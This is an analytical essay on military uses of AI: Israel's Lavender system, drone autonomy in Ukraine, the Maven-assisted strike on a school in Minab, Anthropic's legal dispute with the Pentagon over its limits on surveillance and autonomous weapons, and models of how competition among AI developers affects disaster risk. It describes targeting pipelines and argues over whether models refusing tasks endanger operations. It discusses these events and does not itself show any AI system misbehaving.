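Officers have little real control over an attack when they see only a name and a score, have seconds to decide and must justify every refusal, even though the records will show that a person approved every strike.

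### Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published in April 2024, draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and had themselves used AI to choose targets. They described a system called Lavender, which compares information about Gaza's residents with information about known militants and scores each resident on how likely they are to be a militant. At its peak, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

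The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army gave general approval for using Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to examine the intelligence behind a name. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man, and called people in his position a "rubber stamp". At that pace, a hundred officers could approve 37,000 names in about two hours, compared with 37 ten-hour days if they spent an hour on each name.

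According to Yuval Abraham's sources, the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the names were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people by mistake. For each junior militant, the army permitted strikes that it expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and for some senior commanders more than 100. The sources also said the army preferred to use unguided bombs on junior militants because it didn't want to waste expensive ones.

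The Conversation describes two related systems that +972 reported on. Habsora proposes buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy? alerts the army when a marked person comes home, often to his family. An army that waits for that alert may find its target more easily, but more civilians will be near him.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. The dispute may be partly about words. A database that ranks people by their resemblance to militants is only an aid if analysts investigate the names, but it comes close to choosing the targets if they spend 20 seconds on each. The crucial disagreement is about how officers checked the names, and the testimony of six anonymous witnesses isn't enough to establish that for the whole army.

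The evidence that the army loosened its rules is stronger. After interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, the *New York Times* reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that nobody but the target would be hurt, and could sometimes risk up to five civilians. The army acknowledged changing its rules after the attack but said it had kept to the law.

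Commanders set those limits, and nothing in the software required them. Under its old limits, the army would have had to cancel many of the strikes on Lavender's targets, because the targets were at home with their relatives. But permission to risk 20 civilians to kill a junior militant has much less effect when an army can name only a few hundred such militants. The rules probably affected the number of deaths in each strike more than the software did, while the software helped the army find so many targets. The shock of 7 October explains why the rules changed so fast, but the commanders who tightened some of them from November 2023 could have done so sooner.

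In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May 2025. That was 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The true share of fighters is probably higher, because the army can't have had every fighter's name. The figures also cover all the ways people died, so they don't measure how many deaths resulted from Lavender's recommendations.

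### Ukraine and Russia

Jamming is a major reason armies in Ukraine are moving towards autonomous weapons. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio. Near the target, where enemy jamming is strongest, the pilot often loses the connection and the drone crashes or misses. So manufacturers have added software that steers the drone at the end of its flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then follows it by camera for the last few hundred metres or more.

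Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Few commanders would refuse software that lets them destroy a vehicle with two drones instead of eight. A person still chooses the target, but once the drone loses its connection to the operator, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

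Both sides now also get round jamming by flying many drones that unwind a long optical fibre behind them. Jammers can't block the signal in the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range, adds weight and can snag or break. Jamming therefore makes autonomy very attractive, but not necessary.

There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 the Ukrainian manufacturer Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had attacked this way on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said the Russian V2U drone could search for and select targets on its own. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukraine had reason to portray Russian weapons as alarming. Investigators can tell from a wreck that a drone carried a camera and a powerful computer, but they cannot easily tell whether a person chose its last target.

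A human pilot does not guarantee restraint. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian forces had used drones to hunt civilians around Kherson, killing almost 150 people in less than a year. The pilots could see their victims on video. More reliable human control would not have saved these victims, because the people in control wanted to kill civilians or had orders to.

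### Venezuela

American forces attacked Caracas in January 2026 and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A month later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had used Anthropic's model Claude in the operation, through the American software company Palantir. Claude's role isn't publicly known. It could have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid, two uses with very different risks. Venezuela's interior minister said about 100 people had died, including soldiers and guards. There is no public evidence that AI contributed to any of the deaths.

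### The school in Minab

Much more is known about an American strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the attackers used highly accurate guided munitions. TribLive reports that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the hits on the site "picture perfect" and thought the attackers had probably misidentified the school.

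Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg how this happened, in an account carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the main American targeting database still listed it as part of the base. Satellite pictures showed the school walled off by 2017, with a football pitch and play markings visible in 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school also had a website.

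Planners at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the site into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and managing attacks. Maven listed the school as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier wars, but Maven helped them do much of the work in minutes. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so their plan depended on hitting everything at once, including fixed sites such as the school. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

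For reasons the officials didn't know, some of Central Command's staff also expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. This is the second kind of automation bias, in which people stop looking because they trust the machine to warn them. Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. That may be correct under its contract, but a system that presents information from 150 sources as one coherent picture can easily make people think somebody has checked it.

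### Who was left to check

The Pentagon used to employ people to look for mistakes like this. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification, and the Biden administration then set up a programme to reduce civilian harm. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* puts its staff at about 200, including roughly 30 at its central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Hegseth dismantled most of the programme. Bloomberg's sources say he cut the staff of several teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. Bryant, whom the Pentagon forced out of the central office, told ProPublica that the programme now exists mostly on paper.

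Nobody from the programme reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were never compulsory, but they had become routine. The officials blame the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining staff out of the planning. They don't know whether a review would have caught the error. It would have had a fair chance, since the reviewers map the civilians around a target and signs of a school had been visible for years. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth that ties the cuts to the attack. No court or official inquiry has published a finding on that accusation.

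Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that people kept the final authority over what to attack, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports. They are probably right, and nothing in the published reporting suggests that Maven launched an attack by itself. But a person who approves a target without learning that it is a school has exercised very little control.

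A military can make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, long before Maven, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had been looking for a Yugoslav arms agency, and its databases didn't show that the embassy had moved to the site three years earlier. An intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building, but the strike went ahead. At Minab, the error also began with a bad record. Commanders and politicians had chosen to hurry and to cut staff, which removed chances to correct it, and misplaced trust in the software made the missing checks seem less necessary.

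### A report that nobody can read

All this comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon hasn't published its findings. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said in October that the investigation had been almost complete for months, and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The report had still not appeared by early December. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. As drafted, the bill would let the Pentagon delay by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

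Legal duties to report can work, though slowly. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen more than a year earlier, in 2025, had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). It did so in a review that Congress requires.

In September, without waiting for the Pentagon, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They said the failure to verify the school "went beyond negligence". Their report isn't binding, and the United States has neither published a defence nor publicly accepted responsibility.

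### Can AI make strikes more precise?

Defenders of military AI argue that it can protect civilians, and in principle they have a good case. Software doesn't get tired, and it can compare current images of 1,000 targets with images from five years ago, which no staff could do by hand. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies and reasons to reject a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This function might have saved the school if Maven had included it in February. The makers were able to add it within months, which suggests that its earlier absence was a choice of priorities.

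Software can get better at detecting objects without getting better at identifying them. In October 2019, while American special forces were raiding the hideout of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, an early version of Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The military rejected his claim. If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the men would have been safer if it had missed it.

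Shabibi has also tried to test the claim of precision with figures from Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the numbers, which count strikes attributed to American forces and the lowest credible number of civilian deaths:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
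| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more bombing and 19 from deadlier strikes. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

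Looser rules for strikes, rather than Maven, could explain the whole rise. In March 2017 President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules there. The looser rules covered less than half of the first period and all of the second. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) adds that the Pentagon still keeps secret how many strikes used Maven. Shabibi's figures are a good reason to doubt that Maven made the campaign much safer for civilians, but they can't show that it made the campaign more dangerous for them.

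A fair test would compare strikes with and without AI in the same war, under the same rules and against similar targets. The Pentagon probably has the records to attempt this, but outsiders don't. The test should also count total civilian deaths. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but an army then carries out three times as many strikes, 50% more civilians die. An official who reported only the deaths per strike would be accurate but would leave out this increase.

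Any army could run a simpler test in an exercise. It could put known schools and clinics on its lists of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers reject, with and without the software, giving them first 20 seconds and then an hour for each target.

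## What happened when AI companies limited military use

A developer that doubts an army will check its targets properly can refuse to sell to it, or sell on condition that the army not use the model for certain tasks. Either choice costs the developer money. Whether it protects anyone depends largely on how easily the army can buy a similar model elsewhere.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, and Google became one of its suppliers. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. But in spring 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, promising not to build weapons, or surveillance tools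 that violate international norms. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

Google's employees had a lot of influence over the company because it was competing for a small number of AI researchers and earned little from Maven compared with its other business. They had much less influence over the Pentagon, which continued the work with other companies, including Palantir. Maven grew into the system that listed the school in Minab as a target. Google's departure may have delayed the project, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

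In February 2025 Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change with the usual argument for racing, writing that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI had loosened its rules a year earlier. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but kept its bans on developing weapons and harming people. It said it wanted clearer rules, and that the old wording ruled out work it approved of, such as helping the Pentagon's research agency secure software that critical infrastructure depends on. That distinction is reasonable, since securing a water company's computers protects the people who rely on it. But OpenAI now had to decide which military uses were acceptable, and it soon accepted more of them. By the end of 2024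 it was working with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

No government ordered either company to change its rules, but the US government did demand a change from Anthropic, whose refusal started its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the history of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always prohibited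 mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks its targets without a person's decision.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it might never have found out if an officer had broken the rules. It also couldn't change or switch off a model after delivering it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", much the same wording Hegseth required for all AI contracts in his January memo. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exceptions. Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged emails and draft clauses for three months. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred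 one.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs.

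The two threats are hard to reconcile as judgements about Claude, because one implies that it is too dangerous to use and the other that it is too important to do without. But they make sense together as bargaining tactics, since both made refusal more harmful to the company.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude even to draft advertisements.

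Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The two sides were still negotiating on 4 March, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they didn't reach a deal.

### What the rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes, but barred the Pentagon from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's own directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids much less than Anthropic's exception did. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. It also said it would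 run the models in its own cloud with its own safety filters, which would give it a practical control that Anthropic lacked. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

In July OpenAI described its contracts in stronger terms. Its statement, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), said they allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. If the contracts ban these uses without qualification, the Pentagon gave OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic. More probably, the statement omits qualifications in the contract. Under the published clause, the law and the Pentagon's policies determine what is forbidden, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would hold whatever the law and those policies allowed.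 The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't check whether the bans are qualified.

By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified networks for lawful purposes. Google was again supplying AI for classified military work, eight years after its staff made it leave Maven.

### Two statutes and two results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes whose disputes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and one of the designations. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.

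By then the United States was at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They might have refused in peacetime too, but they cited the war as a reason, which fits the claim that courts restrain governments less in wartime.

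The final rulings also went in different directions:

| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | Section 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage or subversion of a system | Sabotage, or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Government punished Anthropic for its speech | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |

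Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought this statute required malice too. The majority didn't dispute Lin's reading of the other statute or her conclusion that Anthropic had no bad motive, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

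But the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that officials wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them in public. She pointed out that the sanctions came the day after Amodei's statement, and that Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Katsas found that officials acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term they considered essential. The timing fits either explanation, because the sanctions also fell on the deadline Hegseth had set before Amodei's statement. Michael's email of 4 March is harder for the government to explain, because an official who believed that Anthropic might sabotage military software would have had little reason to keep negotiating to buy from the company.

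The two courts also described the evidence differently. Steptoe reports that the majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a potential operation would violate its terms. According to Lin, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

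Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government asked the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had announced no decision by early December, so the designation under section 4713 still stands, and the Pentagon can tell its contractors not to use Claude on Pentagon work. Steptoe notes that the Pentagon had not yet posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

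### The government's case

Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can ban a weapon, but no voter chose Amodei. A supplier that disliked one of America's alliances could also refuse to let its model help defend that ally against an invasion. Many people who admire Anthropic's refusal would want the government to overrule this one. It is hard to think of a rule that would protect Anthropic's refusal but not the other supplier's, unless lawmakers decide which uses are wrong, in which case the company no longer makes the decision.

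A commander also has to know that a model will work when needed. Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A ship's crew with a minute to stop a swarm of drones would not have time to call. In the ruling, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

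During the litigation, the government dropped part of this argument, the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and on updates it could in theory supply. Lin records that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. Testing might still miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances, so the worry is reasonable. But it applies to every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, as all the leading American developers do.

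Michael has also defended keeping Claude away from contractors. In an interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he asked who is in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He argued that depending on a tool is a risk if those companies can't use it for weapons work. He said Anthropic forbids weapons development and battlefield management, which goes beyond the two exceptions in the court record.

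These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, which Lin agreed it was free to do. They are much weaker reasons for Hegseth's original ban, which would have stopped contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

### The company's case

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. For autonomous warfare, it thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A developer sees far more of a model's failures than any one customer, but the Pentagon knows more about the battlefield and can run its own tests. The reliability argument should also weaken as models improve, so it supports a temporary limit better than a permanent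 one.

Surveillance is different, because a more reliable model would make it easier. Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy some records of people's movements and browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts who had to read these records themselves could follow only a few people, but a model could combine the records into profiles of almost everyone. "All lawful uses" would then allow much more than lawmakers foresaw. The government can answer that Congress should change the law, but that may take years, and Anthropic would be supplying the tool in the meantime.

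Anthropic's supporters also argue that the punishment will deter other companies. MeriTalk reports that 17 former national security officials, who had served under both parties, told the appeals court on 20 October that no company can keep its promises on safety "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation".

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million, but the company told Lin that the full set of sanctions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be at least ten times the value of the contract. A company willing to give up $200 million for a principle might well accept all lawful uses if refusing cost $2 billion. However, the estimate is Anthropic's own, and Lin blocked the broadest sanctions before they took full effect.

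It is too early to tell how much the punishment has deterred anyone. OpenAI still publishes limits on military use, and 38 employees of major AI companies backed Anthropic in Lin's court. Anthropic is doing well, and its shares closed 17% above their offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. But most of its customers are civilian, and a small company that sold mainly to military contractors could hardly have taken the same risk.

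### How far the Pentagon could replace Claude

The Pentagon couldn't replace Claude quickly because Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It kept using Claude in the war against Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September a Pentagon official said that 90% of the classified workload had moved.

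The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 1 September, so most of the move took about as long as planned, even in wartime. The figure doesn't show how well the new models perform, and the last 10% may include the hardest work. The official also had a reason to make the change sound easy. But if the figure is roughly right, Anthropic's refusal disrupted the Pentagon's work for some months and did not stop it from using AI.

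The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, nevertheless kept using Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair software vulnerabilities. The Pentagon replaced Claude where other models were good enough but kept using Anthropic's model where it was distinctly better. This suggests that a supplier's bargaining power depends on its lead over the next-best model. Such leads seldom last long. Even with Mythos, Anthropic did not get the government to accept its two exceptions.

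By refusing, Anthropic avoided licensing two uses that it considered wrong and delayed the Pentagon's use of unrestricted models for some classified work. The refusal also made public a dispute that officials would probably have preferred to settle privately, and OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance in the argument that followed.

But the refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from pursuing autonomous weapons or surveillance with another company's model. It may even have made some future misuse easier, because the supplier that objected most to those uses has lost much of its classified work. A company that stays can warn officials about a model's faults and try to negotiate better terms, but only if officials believe it might leave. That threat will worry them less now that they have seen how quickly they can change suppliers.

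### If every supplier refused

If all eight suppliers had insisted on Anthropic's two exceptions, Hegseth couldn't have told Amodei that other companies had no such concerns, and he would have had nowhere to move 90% of the work. He would have had to accept the limits, do without frontier models, build his own or force a company to comply.

Such a refusal would be hard to sustain. If each of the eight had an independent 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them would refuse is only 43%. Each refusal also makes agreeing more profitable for the remaining suppliers, because a company that agrees alone gets all the business. The companies are in a prisoner's dilemma if they care mainly about the contracts, or an assurance game if each would rather refuse as long as the others do. If they signed an agreement to reassure one another, American competition law might treat it as an illegal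 boycott. A law that applied to all of them would avoid the problem.

The Pentagon could also run open-weight models, which it can use without a supplier's permission. If every frontier developer refused to supply it, the Pentagon might be set back by only a few months in general ability, based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier. The delay could be longer, since some of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the Pentagon would hesitate to trust them with secrets.

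The government could also try compulsion. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can be used to make a developer supply a model on terms it rejects. Even if it can, forcing a company to hand over a finished model is much easier than forcing its researchers to do good work on the next one. A joint refusal would therefore work best against uses that need the developers' continuing help, such as training a model to recognise targets and retraining it as the enemy changes its camouflage. It would be least effective against uses that an existing model already handles well, which may include summarising the private records of millions of people.

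## What can keep restraint in place while rivals compete

A company or country that holds back alone may be replaced by a less careful rival, as Anthropic largely was at the Pentagon. Lasting restraint requires changing the conditions of the race. The reward for coming first could shrink, the competitors could be fewer or less hostile, rushing could carry greater disadvantages, or each competitor could see more of what the others are doing.

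### How much each change might achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model for comparing some of these remedies. Three developers start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A disaster at any one developer ruins all three, and slower progress usually makes disaster less likely because safety researchers have more time to learn.

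Another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger by more than some minimum. Gan measures danger as the hazard added up over the whole period. Under a rule that binds everyone, the developers all finish together, so a month's delay costs them only the interest on postponed profits, *r*. For a developer that is racing, the minimum reduction is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of developers, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The interest is multiplied by *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the minimum is 8.25%, or 33 times what it is under a common rule. Each developer therefore refuses many months of delay that would make all three better off.

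Gan's calculations give these results:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 75% |
| A head start counts half as much | 8% | 49% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 53% |
| All three spend 25% on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One developer slows down alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
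| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% starting risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that the developers would race at the speed in that scenario. The table is useful for comparing remedies but not for predicting how likely a disaster is. If the starting risk is 25%, the unlimited common rule lowers it to about 4%.

One developer's restraint does some good in this model, but only about a quarter as much as the same restraint by all three. Developers respond to extra spending on safety by racing faster, which reduces its benefit. The unlimited common rule works best, but it almost stops capability research and lengthens the period from 18 months to 69.

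### Sharing methods and joining forces

Gan finds that if all developers published their findings at once, they would slow to the pace set by the common rule even without that rule, because nobody could get ahead by working faster. Merely knowing how capable rivals are, as teams can in *Racing to the Precipice*, doesn't have this effect.

DeepSeek and other developers already publish models and some of their methods, but this falls well short of what Gan's result requires. A developer that publishes six months late keeps its head start for those six months, and it can withhold its best methods. Publishing also helps anyone who wants to misuse the technology, and it helps foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out.

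In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project and assist it, typically once that project had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Keeping this promise would reduce the number of racers. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when five teams have an enmity of 1, μ is 2 and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, one team dropping out lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 50%. But OpenAI would have to drop out just when winning looked closest and most valuable.

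### What competitors may agree

Calls to slow down increased in 2026, with the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July and Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that developers coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

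Embedded evaluators could tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises. Rivals have little reason to believe the company's word alone. This works only if the evaluators can see unreleased models and report what they find. A company that can end the arrangement at any time may do so as soon as the findings become awkward.

Coordinating the pace of AI development is legally riskier, because American courts are very suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they produce. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that it forbade its members to compete on price because cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls. An agreement to slow research can protect the public, but it can also spare companies the expense of improving their products.

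Antitrust law allows some cooperation. Gan notes that the Justice Department weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and safety standards rather than condemning them automatically. Companies therefore take much less legal risk by agreeing on how to test a model than by agreeing on when to release one, although the table suggests that limiting speed would reduce the danger more.

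Governments can also permit rivals to agree on restraint. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, has a provision that protects government-approved agreements between competitors from antitrust suits. Officials used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An administration that wanted developers to slow down together could try the same approach or impose a rule on all of them.

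### Making haste more expensive

Liability raises the cost of rushing, but only up to what a company can pay. Lawmakers have partly dealt with this problem for oil tankers. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, Congress passed a law in 1990 that made tanker owners liable without proof of negligence and required them to show they could pay. It also phased out single-hulled tankers. Large spills became much rarer, though better ship design and navigation probably explain part of the decline. A similar rule could make AI developers insure themselves against ordinary accidents, but no insurer could cover the loss of control over a superintelligence.

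Mandatory audits don't depend on anyone being able to pay for harm afterwards. Their main weakness is that auditors may come to depend on the company they are checking. Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry after Airbus announced a more efficient aircraft, and the American aviation regulator left much of the safety checking to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that few pilots knew about pushed the planes' noses down. Audits of AI companies would be more trustworthy if a regulator chose and paid the auditors, and if the auditors could delay a release.

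### The White House Accord

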